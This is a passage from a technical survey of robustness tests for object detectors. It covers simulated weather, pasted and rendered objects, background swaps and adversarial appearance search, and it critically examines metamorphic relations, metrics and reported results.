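Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people isn't necessarily better for training detectors. People judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older dataset's in 93% of comparisons. Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on each kind of simulated fog and then on real fog. The detectors scored about the same, with 27.2 mAP for the new fog and 27.9 for the older method.

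Halder and colleagues report that further training on simulated rain improved detection on real rainy images from the nuScenes dataset by 15%, so the simulated rain must share some useful features with real rain.

The results conflict most clearly on darkness. All four of Pettersen and Zhu's models had an AFFC of at least 0.88 under digital darkening, and they concluded that the models can work effectively at night. But the camera detector lost more than a third of its score at night in the recordings that Mirza and colleagues used. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves its shadows and highlights where they were and adds no sensor noise or headlight glare. AFFC also counts only the best-recognised object in each image, so a model can score well by recognising a large car nearby while missing a pedestrian at the edge of the road. The recordings are therefore much better evidence of how detectors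 perform at night.

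## Tests that insert objects

Inserting a single object, unlike adding bad weather, leaves most of the image unchanged, so a tester can check whether the detector's output for the unchanged parts stays the same. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) found that an inserted object sometimes changes the detector's output for those parts.

### Object transplanting

In a method they call object transplanting, Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an object out of one COCO photograph along its labelled outline and pasted it into another. They then moved it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels and ran the detector at every position, which gives about a thousand edited images for a typical pair of photographs.

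"The Elephant in the Room" takes its title from an example that inserts an elephant into an image of a living room. A Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one of them. With the elephant at some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book, and at one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

The other test images came from random pairs of photographs. The five detectors had COCO scores between 21 and 43 mAP, and the best of them also made such errors. After the researchers added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, that detector labelled one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers ranked the edited images by how many new classes appeared in the output, so the printed examples are among the worst.

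A detector that fails on an elephant in a living room has probably not been trained on images that show the two together. To avoid such unfamiliar combinations, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to new places within the same photograph, and similar errors appeared. For example, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote".

To estimate how often this happens, they moved an added object across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. They paired each original box with a box of the same class in the edited image and computed

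$$S=\frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of all pairs}}{\max(|D'|-1,\;|D|)},$$

where $|D|$ and $|D'|$ are the numbers of boxes before and after the edit. Subtracting 1 allows for a box around the new object. A score of 1 means that nothing else changed. The table gives the share of positions at which $S$ fell below three thresholds.

| Positions included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
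| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| New object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| New object covers no original box | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the large changes involve covering the original objects, which can make them hard for anyone to recognise. The bottom row is more surprising because nothing there hides them.

The 4.5% leaves out some serious errors. If a detector loses one of four objects and the other boxes do not move, $S$ is 0.75, well above 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 catches this loss but also trivial changes, such as every 100-pixel-wide box moving sideways by 3 pixels. The share of positions with a serious change to an uncovered object is therefore probably between 4.5% and 9%, though 29 images are too few for a precise estimate.

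### How a pasted object can affect a distant one

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. The pasted outline creates abrupt edges unlike those in ordinary photographs. The detector may have learned which objects tend to appear together. Its output may also change when an object moves by a few pixels, because the pooling layers in many networks are sensitive to small shifts.

Non-maximum suppression, the step that discards near-duplicate boxes, could spread an error from one object to another. Suppose the detector draws a strong box A and a weaker box B around overlapping objects, and A suppresses B. If the new object partly covers A's object, A may disappear and B may then survive. B could then suppress a third box further away. DETR and YOLO26 skip this step, so this can't happen in them, although the other causes could still apply.

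The researchers think the main cause is what they call feature interference. A detector classifies an object from features that also contain information about nearby pixels, including some outside the object's box. In their example, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box didn't change the label. Blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat", and filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". So the label depended on pixels that weren't part of the cat, both inside and outside the box. But this is only one example, and black areas and random noise are as unnatural in an image as a pasted elephant.

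### MetaOD

Wang and Su (2019) turned insertion into an automatic test called MetaOD. It needs only a detector's output, so it also works on commercial services whose inner workings are hidden. The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract objects from a collection of photographs and save them as cut-outs.
2. For each background photograph, select cut-outs similar to the objects already in it.
3. Resize the selected cut-out to suit the scene.
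4. Insert it near the existing objects but not over them.
5. If the detector makes an error, move the cut-out towards the centroid, or central point, of the existing objects for as long as the error persists.

Nobody needs to label the edited images, because MetaOD checks them with a metamorphic relation. Let $D(x)$ be the set of detections on the original image $x$, let $x+o$ be the image after the insertion of object $o$, and let $D_o$ be any detection of the new object. The relation is

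$$D(x+o)\setminus D_o = D(x).$$

The detections must stay the same apart from those of the inserted object. For example, if a street contains cars A, B and C, and MetaOD adds a fourth car, N, the detections of A, B and C must not change.

| Found before | Found after | Relation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C, N | Holds | No error |
| A, B, C | A, C, N | Broken | The detector lost B |
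| A, B, C | A, B, C | Holds | The detector missed the new car |
| A, B | A, B, N | Holds | The detector missed C both times |
| A, B | A, B, C, N | Broken | The detector corrected its earlier mistake |

Wang and Su tested four commercial services and four pre-trained models. About 13% of the edited images (38,345 of 292,206) broke the relation. In a comparison of placement methods, guided placement found 2,529 errors and random placement 1,454. All the failures they inspected by hand were recognition failures, in which a detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there, rather than wrong classes or badly placed boxes.

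Retraining a model with the images that had caused errors raised its mAP from 9.3 to 10.5, a relative gain of 13%. Both scores are very low for a detector, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good detector would improve.

Wang and Su described MetaOD as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. Earlier the same year, *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) had already applied metamorphic relations to ten detection models, though its purpose was to measure how much a model's output depends on features of the object itself.

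### What a broken relation can show

A broken relation proves that the detector's two outputs disagree, but not that the second is wrong, because MetaOD uses the first as the reference without checking it against labels. In the example, the detector fails the test in the last row even though its output improves, and passes in the third and fourth rows even though it misses a car. The 13% is therefore not an error rate in the usual sense, and without labels we can't tell how many of the 38,345 images show a new mistake.

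Exact equality would also be too strict. A 100-pixel-wide box that moves by 2 pixels has changed, but its IoU with the old box is still 0.96. MetaOD and several later tools instead measure agreement with AP, using the original detections as the labels. If the detector loses B in the example, the AP is 0.67. A small shift of a box does not change AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

However, this softer test depends on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose the original output is A and B, and a wrong third box appears after the insertion. The AP stays at 1.00 if the new box has the lowest confidence, but falls to 0.67 if it has the highest. So the test could miss an extra box that would still make a car brake.

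#### Paste edges

Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves listed the edges of a pasted object as a possible cause of failure. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* argues more broadly that failure on an image that looks unreal to people may reveal little about a detector's ability. The paper proposes inserting vehicles reconstructed in 3D from photographs instead.

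MetaOD partly answers this objection, because a car of a plausible size beside other cars is a fairer test than an elephant in a living room. Cut-out edges also don't seem to explain all the errors, since both placement methods produce them and guided placement found 74% more errors. But guided placement puts those edges closer to the existing objects, where they could cause more errors. The comparison therefore shows that position matters, but not whether the detector reacts to the car or to its outline.

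The same problem arises with any pasted object. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes adding a cut-out hand and forearm to pictures of waste, because people hold the objects in the real photographs. The researchers decline to attribute any difference to context alone, since the cut-out also adds texture, boundaries and occlusion. A null edit or a blank patch with the same outline would help separate these effects.

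### Rendered objects and true labels

A flat cut-out has no depth, so MetaOD can't locate the road. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, point out that it may leave a car hanging in the air. Their tool inserts cars into KITTI driving scenes, using LiDAR measurements for depth. It finds the road surface, picks a position and heading that avoid collisions, and renders a 3D car as the real camera would have seen it. A second network adjusts the car's colours, and the software hides any part that should be behind a closer object.

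MultiTest also uses a stricter relation. With $G_o$ as the true box of the inserted object, it requires

$$D(x+o)\approx D(x)\cup G_o,$$

so a detector that misses the new car fails. In practice, the tool scores the output against KITTI's labels plus a label for each new car, which removes the problem of corrected mistakes. If an inserted car covers more than 90% of an existing one, the hidden car no longer counts.

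Gao and colleagues tested both tools on 200 KITTI scenes. The results below show the average drop in AP for ordinary 2D boxes across four detection systems.

| Method | Fall in AP |
|---|---|
| MetaOD | 0.62 |
| MultiTest, random choice of insertions | 11.49 |
| MultiTest, guided choice | 18.47 |

The small figure for MetaOD shows that an insertion can break the relation in many images and still barely lower the score against true labels, because some of the changes correct the detector's mistakes, which raises AP, and many others are minor. The two studies used different detectors and scenes, so we can't compare 0.62 points directly with 13% of images. Three of the four systems here also had LiDAR data.

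MultiTest's much larger figures have other causes besides better placement. It inserts up to three cars per scene, and the guided version keeps only insertions that increase an error score. Unlike MetaOD, it also penalises a detector for missing the inserted cars, so some of the loss may come from detectors failing to recognise rendered cars.

The retraining results fit this suspicion. Cascade R-CNN, a camera-only detector, scored 60.2 AP on MultiTest's images before retraining and 94.9 after retraining on other MultiTest images. The second score is higher than the 90.2 it originally scored on KITTI's own benchmark, so it may have learned to recognise MultiTest's rendering style. After retraining on MetaOD's images instead, it scored 60.0 on MultiTest's images.

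Rendering also did not make single insertions look much more realistic, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares the features of edited and real images, and lower values mean a closer match. With one object inserted, it was 65.6 for MetaOD's images and 62.5 for MultiTest's. However, the distance is calculated over the whole picture, so it may not reflect a flaw such as one floating car.

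### Other relations

Later tools use different edits and different rules for checking the detector's output. *ObjTest* can insert, remove or replace objects in images from COCO, PASCAL VOC and BDD100K, and it saves a matching label with each new image. It was applied to three sizes of YOLOv5, using object cut-outs chosen by hand for their clear outlines.

Traffic lights need a rule in which the correct answer changes. *TigAug* (2025) uses two kinds of relation for traffic light detectors. If the software adds rain or a camera effect, the detections should stay the same. If it moves a light or changes its colour, the output should change in the same way:

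$$D(\tau(x))=\tau(D(x)),$$

where $\tau$ is the edit. A light that turns from red to green should keep its box and get a new class. A detector that still reports red breaks this relation, although it would satisfy MetaOD's rule that nothing else may change.

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a tool that inserts and deletes objects in test scenes for vehicles that share their sensor data. To remove badly made scenes, the tool discards any in which no single vehicle's detector finds the edited object. Like other automatic filters, this one can also remove the hardest valid scenes.

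### Generated objects and current detectors

Image generators can paint an object directly into a scene, which avoids the sharp outline of a cut-out. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* uses this method to test a Faster R-CNN and four detectors that accept text prompts. The researchers took 179 street photographs, each with one labelled obstacle, such as a toy, and used Stable Diffusion to replace the obstacle. Their prompts combined up to four random dictionary words, so the results were often strange hybrids. They discarded failed images by hand, leaving 3,539.

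Grounding DINO missed generated objects only slightly more often than real ones. With the prompt "object", it missed 14% of the real obstacles and 16% of the generated objects. With "something on the street", it missed 44% and 54%, so the wording of the prompt mattered far more than whether the object was real. Faster R-CNN instead missed more of the real obstacles (79%) than of the generated objects (38%).

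On the stricter metric, AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, Grounding DINO fell from 54.9 on real obstacles to 19.8 on generated ones, even though its precision-recall area at a threshold of 0.5 hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the generated objects may not look realistic enough. Poor labels seem at least as likely a cause, because the generator doesn't always fill the region it repaints. In a related test, the painted objects were so much smaller than their labels that the researchers lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1.

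Their most interesting finding is that the same scenes were hard whatever object the generator painted. They made four sets of edited images with different generator settings, counted the misses in each scene, and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the sets. The correlations with the real obstacles were lower but still substantial, between 0.44 and 0.61.

The researchers then chose several scenes and painted objects at 2,000 random places on the road in each. Grounding DINO missed objects in clusters, and it found nearly everything elsewhere on the same road. The clusters remained when every object was a robot. They moved when the researchers changed the prompt or the detector, which faults in the painted images alone can't explain. Such faults could still produce some of the clustering if the generator works badly on certain parts of a road. Rosenfeld and colleagues had also found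 that a detector could recognise an object in one place and miss it in another.

The effects can be much smaller when an inserted object belongs in the scene. *MObI* (2025) uses a diffusion model to replace 372 objects in nuScenes driving scenes, each with a new picture of the same object generated from a view of it at another time. BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, gave the replaced objects slightly lower confidence scores, and its boxes around the untouched objects stayed almost the same. This is reassuring for generative editing, but the test doesn't cover unusual objects or detectors without LiDAR.

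Current detectors can also find rendered objects reliably. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted people and cars into the path of a moving vehicle to test whether driving models would brake. It rendered each object in 3D with a contact shadow and matched its blur, noise and colour to the photograph. The six driving models reacted weakly, so the researchers checked whether the objects were recognisable. D-FINE-X, a detector fine-tuned on COCO, found 99.3% of them at confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. Most of the objects it missed were poorly lit or only partly in view.

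They also tested three of the driving models on 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead. None produced a safe plan when the collision was a second or less away, so artificial-looking objects can't be the only reason for the weak reactions.

Several factors could explain the contrast with the elephant. D-FINE-X is a stronger detector, and people and cars are common classes in a street. The objects were also close, since a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, covers only 22 metres in two seconds, the longest interval. Theodoridis and colleagues checked only whether the detector found the new object. Their edited images differ from the originals only in that object and its shadow, so the same pairs could be used to test whether D-FINE-X's detections in the rest of the street also change.

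## Tests that separate an object from its context

An object pasted into a photograph brings its own edges and lighting, so it's hard to attribute its effect on the detector to context alone. Researchers can also keep a labelled object as it is and replace everything around it. If the detector then misses the object, it was probably relying on the surroundings, provided the edit didn't damage or hide the object. Collected photographs, such as those that Zhao and colleagues used, don't allow this control.

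### Why detectors use context

A few dark pixels on a distant road are probably a car, while the same pixels on a kitchen table are probably something else. During training, a detector can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, whether inside or outside the object's box.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) point out in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* that even Faster R-CNN, which classifies cropped regions, can use patterns outside the box. It crops the backbone's features, which already contain information from outside the crop.

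They demonstrated the risk with a toy problem. One quarter of each image showed either a pullover or a shirt, and a small network had to identify the garment. The other quarters were either black or showed items such as bags and sandals. The table gives the accuracy of three networks. One crops the garment from the image first, another crops it from the features as Faster R-CNN does, and the third uses the whole image as YOLO does.

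| Items in the other quarters | Crops the image | Crops the features | Uses the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Always the same for each garment | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| The same in training, swapped in testing | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

In the last row, pullovers appeared with one set of neighbours throughout training and shirts with another, and the researchers swapped the sets for the test. The two networks with access to the neighbours had learned to classify the garment by them, so they misclassified almost every image.

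Context in real photographs is less predictable, but it still affects accuracy. Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything outside an object's true box in COCO photographs, then restored the surroundings in steps. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 named the object most accurately (90.2% and 87%) with 100 pixels restored on each side, and restoring more lowered their accuracy. The effect of context varied greatly between classes. Removing all context lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 61% for bottles but raised it by 2% for sinks.

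They also blacked out the object and left the background. YOLOv3 was 4.7% more accurate with only the background than with only the object. However, the black rectangle still revealed the object's position, size and rough shape, so the detector had more information than the context alone.

Roads seem especially important for detecting vehicles. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, show a simulated street in which YOLOv8 correctly detected three of four vehicles, but only one after they masked the road. In real street photographs, they set a detector's features to zero over either the road or the sky. Removing the road harmed detection more, particularly of small vehicles. They suggest that roads fill more of the picture than vehicles do and look simpler, so a network learns them sooner and then uses them to predict vehicles.

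Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, report that adding a separate component to reason about context often brings only modest or marginal gains. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, attribute these small gains to detectors already absorbing context during training.

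### Objects on random backgrounds

A simple way to measure how much a detector relies on context is to move objects onto unrelated backgrounds. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, cut the objects out of 500 Cityscapes street photographs and blended them into randomly chosen background photographs. The mAP of a standard detector with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 65.4 to 43.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

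The researchers suspected the backbone's max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of features and so can mix object with background. They replaced it with "mask pooling", which averages only the object's pixels or only the background's, whichever the patch has more of. The modified detector scored 73.6 on the original photographs and 59.8 on random backgrounds.

Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The score of a second detector, whose EfficientNet-B0 backbone has no max-pooling layer, still fell from 39.9 to 9.2 on random backgrounds. Mask pooling also needs the true outline of every object when the detector runs, which reveals where the objects are. When Son and colleagues enlarged the outlines to create errors of about 10%, the modified detector's score on the original photographs fell to 65.6, almost the same as the standard detector's.

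### ObjectCompose

Malik and colleagues, who used a masking check to show that LANCE damages objects, also tested detectors with their own editor. A segmentation model outlines the object, a captioning model describes the photograph, and an image generator repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt. The prompt can be the caption or a request for, say, a vivid, colourful background. To make adversarial backgrounds, the software starts from the caption and adjusts the generated picture over 30 rounds to change a classifier's features as much as possible.

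The detection test used COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 hand-picked COCO photographs with clearly visible objects. The detector was Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object. The table compares Mask R-CNN with the average of seven classifiers trained to name the largest object in a COCO photograph.

| Background | Mask R-CNN box AP | Share lost | Classifier accuracy | Share lost |
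|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.99 | | 87.21 | |
| Coloured | 48.12 | 17% | 66.66 | 24% |
| Textured | 45.79 | 21% | 63.99 | 27% |
| Adversarial | 37.10 | 36% | 58.68 | 33% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that new backgrounds affect detectors less than classifiers, and suggest that this is because detectors are trained on objects in context. The figures for coloured and textured backgrounds fit this conclusion. But adversarial backgrounds, which the software had tuned against a classifier, still lowered Mask R-CNN's score by a slightly larger proportion than the classifiers' scores. Backgrounds tuned against Mask R-CNN itself might lower its score further.

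The results for backgrounds repainted from the original caption also count against the conclusion. The classifiers lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on them, but Mask R-CNN's AP for outlines fell from 56.3 to 44.8, slightly below its 45.1 on coloured backgrounds. As with DETR, much of Mask R-CNN's loss may therefore come from flaws in the repainting, which affect a classifier less because it only has to name the largest object.

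The researchers acknowledge that textured backgrounds can also camouflage an object, and they enlarged the outlines slightly to reduce the problem. A person might miss a camouflaged object too, so a detector's failure to find one isn't evidence that it relies on context.

### ContextShift: moved objects and plain backgrounds

*ContextShift*, published in June 2026, cuts and pastes real objects instead of using a text-guided generator. It starts from the 4,952 COCO validation photographs that contain at least one labelled object. The dataset has 131,885 images, including 24,121 unedited copies for comparison. The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, YOLO26M and two recent DETR-style detectors, RF-DETR-L and D-FINE-L. They used a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

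One part of the dataset rotates, resizes or moves a single object in each photograph, and an inpainting network fills the gap the object leaves. The other part keeps all the labelled objects and replaces the background with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. The table gives the average change for the five detectors relative to the original photographs. The first four rows include results only for the altered object.

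| Edit | Missed detections | False positives | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the object | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
| Shrinking it | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Enlarging it | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
| Moving it | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |
| Solid colour background | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |
| Smooth gradient background | +19.6% | −36.8% | −17.2% |
| Blurry noise background | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |

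The paper's summary table lists the change in missed detections for moved objects as −16.4%, but the minus sign is a mistake. The results for the individual detectors are +8.9%, +20.7%, +40.7%, +12.0% and −0.2%, which average +16.4%.

The researchers treat all four edits to the object as changes of context, but rotating and shrinking also change its appearance. A person turned sideways looks unlike most people in the training images, and a shrunken cup has fewer pixels. Moving the object tests context more cleanly, and its effect is much smaller.

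Solid-colour backgrounds also do little harm on average, although they remove the entire scene. YOLO26M missed 2.7% fewer objects against them, while Faster R-CNN missed 42.6% more. These images still contain some context, because each object appears with the other labelled objects around it.

### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

To test natural backgrounds, the researchers needed a measure of how well an object fits a scene. They chose normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a type of scene occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

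$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2 P(o,p)-\log_2\big(P(o)P(p)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}.$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of images that contain the object, $P(p)$ is the share that show the scene type, and $P(o,p)$ is the share with both. Suppose a scene type makes up 1% of images, an object appears in 2%, and the two occur together in 0.8%. By chance they would coincide in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of images, or 0.02%, so the true share is 40 times higher. The NPMI is then

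$$\frac{\log_2 40}{-\log_2 0.008}\approx\frac{5.32}{6.97}\approx 0.76.$$

A score of 0 means the object and scene occur together as often as expected by chance. The score is 1 if each occurs only with the other, and −1 if they never occur together.

*ContextShift* takes its frequencies from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 scene types. YOLO-World searched these photographs for COCO's 80 object classes. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

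YOLO-World may rely on context too. If it finds pizzas more easily in pizzerias, NPMI overstates how strongly the two are associated. The researchers recalculated the scores with each of the five tested detectors and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 with the original scores, but the detectors could all share this bias. NPMI also ignores position, size and lighting, so a car floating above a motorway gets the same score as a car driving on it.

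### Natural backgrounds

For each object, the software selects 30 Places365 backgrounds that are spread along the NPMI scale and contain no detectable objects. It creates these images during the test, so they aren't part of the 131,885. The main test uses 1,079 photographs that contain only one labelled object, from 30 classes such as vehicles, animals and furniture. A second test uses all 4,952 photographs and scores one randomly chosen object in each. "AP kept" is the average AP on the new backgrounds as a share of the original AP.

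| Detector | Missed detections, main test | AP kept, main test | Missed detections, second test | AP kept, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | 81% | +27.1% | 75% |
| D-FINE-L | +151.5% | 87% | +57.0% | 79% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | 89% | +71.8% | 78% |
| RF-DETR-L | +183.9% | 78% | +51.4% | 75% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | 93% | +23.5% | 92% |

The researchers argue that AP hides the rise in missed detections. But a large percentage rise can also come from a small starting number. If YOLO26M missed 5 objects in 100, a rise of 158.6% would raise that to about 13. Its recall would fall from 95% to 87%, a loss of about 8%, which is close to its 7% loss of AP. The two measures may therefore mostly describe the same loss on different scales. Missing 13 hands in every 100 instead of 5 would still be a serious failure in a saw's safety system.

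The percentages also depend on how the researchers weight the backgrounds. They average along the NPMI scale, where strongly associated pairs are spread thinly. In the second test, the most compatible fifth of pairs has scores from 0.04 to 0.74, about 60% of the range covered, so it counts for far more than a fifth of the average.

As a check, the researchers repeated the test with two other ways of ordering the backgrounds. The first compared the spelling of the object's and scene's names, which is unrelated to their appearance. Missed detections still rose by 40% to 126%, which suggests that swapping the background harms detection even when the ordering is meaningless. The second used the raw frequency with which the object and scene occur together. Missed detections rose for Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR-L but fell for the other three detectors, although all five drew fewer boxes.

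#### Missing boxes or low confidence

A detector can miss an object because it draws no suitable box or because it draws one but gives it too little confidence. To separate these causes, *ContextShift* counts an object as having a candidate box if any box with a confidence of at least 0.01 overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The results below are from the second test, with the object-background pairs divided into fifths by NPMI.

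| Compatibility | NPMI | Objects with a candidate box | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On the least compatible backgrounds, the number of candidate boxes fell much more than confidence did. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects.

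The confidence column probably understates the effect on confidence, because it covers only objects that have a candidate box both before and after the edit. If a box's confidence falls from 0.30 to 0.005, the object drops out of the average and counts as having no candidate. The pattern also doesn't hold for solid colours, where candidate boxes fell by 2.8% and confidence by 3.0%.

Detectors did best on backgrounds that were moderately compatible with the object, which is surprising because a familiar scene should help. The researchers suggest that detectors learn specific combinations of lighting, size and position, and that a pasted object may not match them even in a suitable scene. The choice of backgrounds could be another reason. For example, motorways usually have vehicles on them, so a motorway photograph with no detectable objects is unusual.

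### Could the editing explain the losses?

Visible seams or mismatched light might make the pasted objects hard to detect, so the researchers tried five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing with brightness correction. Blending changed the size of the losses but not the general shape of the curves.

The software pasted objects in the same way onto the middle and lowest fifths of backgrounds, but 3.6% of candidate boxes disappeared in the middle fifth, compared with 22.5% in the lowest. Pasting alone therefore can't explain most of the larger loss unless it does more damage on incompatible backgrounds. It might, since an indoor object probably matches the light in a snowy field less well than the light in another room. A null edit, which pastes the object back onto its own background, would help measure the damage from pasting, but the paper doesn't report one.

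The researchers also checked for the same pattern in unedited COCO photographs. A classifier assigned each photograph to a Places365 scene type, which gave them 36,335 object-scene pairs to sort by NPMI. All five detectors again did best in the middle fifth. In the lowest fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower and missed detections were 29% to 66% higher. In the highest fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower.

These photographs contain no pasted objects, so seams can't explain the result. However, the fifths contain different objects, and those in unlikely scenes may also be smaller, rarer or more often hidden. The pasted images avoid this problem because each object appears on backgrounds from across the scale. Both tests show more missed detections in incompatible scenes, and they have different weaknesses, so together they are fairly good evidence that context affects detection.

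The evidence for a fall in false positives is much less convincing. They fell by 33% to 61% in the main test, but the researchers had chosen backgrounds without detectable objects, which left little for a detector to box by mistake. In the unedited photographs, Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR-L and YOLO26M produced 1% to 8% more false positives in the lowest fifth than in the middle fifth. A detector in an unfamiliar place may therefore miss more objects without producing fewer false positives.

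### Retraining with changed contexts

The researchers also tested whether training on edited images makes a detector more robust. They retrained one version of YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images alone and eight others with about 11,000 edited images added, each using one kind of edit. On 990 unedited validation images, all eight had a higher AP than the COCO-only version (0.888 to 0.904, compared with 0.877) and 9% to 22% fewer missed detections per image.

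The improvements in AP and missed detections are probably the same improvement reported twice. The two figures add up to exactly 1 in every row of the results, so one seems to have been calculated from the other. The retrained detectors also drew 22% to 36% more boxes. Per image, the version trained on swapped backgrounds drew at least 0.3 more boxes but found only 0.022 more of the objects counted. The results don't show whether the other new boxes were false positives or correct boxes around other objects.

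The paper also reports that training on swapped backgrounds improved robustness to the other kinds of edit by 11.3 points. This comparison is unfair because it averages the retrained detector's results over four kinds of edit but the ordinary detector's over five, including swapped backgrounds, on which the ordinary detector does worst. Over the same four kinds, the share of AP kept rises only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

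Training on an edit helped with that same edit. Training on rotated objects raised the share of AP kept under rotation from 59% to 82%, and training on swapped backgrounds raised the share kept on new backgrounds from 35% to 39%. The original YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP on natural backgrounds in the main test, so the retraining experiment must have tested backgrounds differently.

In earlier work, however, Dvornik and colleagues found that pasting objects at random positions in PASCAL VOC training photographs didn't improve detection, whichever blending method they used. Detection did improve when a network first chose positions where the surroundings suited the object, at least when labelled examples were scarce. The team had only 1,464 training photographs with outlined objects, so the unrealistic scenes may have interfered more with learning than in *ContextShift*, where more than nine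 in ten training images still showed objects in their usual places.

### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Malik and colleagues report AP losses on new backgrounds similar to those in *ContextShift*. In their tests, Mask R-CNN lost 17% of its AP on coloured backgrounds and 21% on textured ones, while the five detectors in *ContextShift* lost between 7% and 25% on natural backgrounds. Malik and colleagues describe detectors as fairly resilient to new backgrounds, whereas *ContextShift* describes a consistent failure.

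Missed detections also rose by similar proportions in the two tests. DETR's recall in the ObjectCompose test fell from 0.81 to 0.71 on textured backgrounds, so the share of objects it missed rose from 19% to 29%. That is a relative increase of about 53%, within the 24% to 72% range in the second *ContextShift* test. The comparison is rough, because COCO's standard recall measure averages over several IoU thresholds and so also penalises loose boxes.

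Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the papers' different baselines. Malik and colleagues compare the detectors with classifiers, whose performance fell even more on coloured and textured backgrounds. *ContextShift* compares each detector's missed detections with its own count on the original photographs, which may have been low.

The photographs also differ, as COCO-DC favours large, distinct objects, which may depend less on context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten backbones on image retrieval, the task of finding pictures similar to a given one. With everything except the object removed, the backbones kept 4% to 33% of their performance for the smallest third of objects and 47% to 98% for the largest third. Size may matter less in detection, since *ContextShift* describes the effect of natural backgrounds as more uniform across object sizes.

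## Tests that change object appearance or generate whole scenes

A tester can also change the object and leave its surroundings alone. SemProbe does this using a text prompt such as "cut-resistant glove". *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) instead presents an automated search for an appearance that makes a particular detector fail.

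### Searching for an appearance that fools the detector

The software separates an object's shape from its appearance. One network divides the object into parts and records only where each part lies. A second encodes each part's appearance as a list of numbers, and a third generates an image of the object from both outputs. To edit a photograph, the software erases the original object, fills the gap and pastes in a version with the same pose but a new appearance.

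Every step of the painting is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in the appearance numbers would affect the detector's loss, a measure of its error. It then changes the numbers in the direction that increases the loss. The search used only ten of these updates.

An unrestricted search often reaches numbers for which the painting network produces unrealistic objects. These fool the detector too, but they reveal little about it. Shetty and colleagues therefore pick $n$ real objects of the same class as templates and require the new appearance of each part $k$ to be a weighted average of theirs:

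$$V_k=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{k,j}V_{k,j},\qquad \alpha_{k,j}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{k,j}=1.$$

Here $V_{k,j}$ describes part $k$ of template $j$. The search looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\lambda L_{\text{obj}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{cls}},$$

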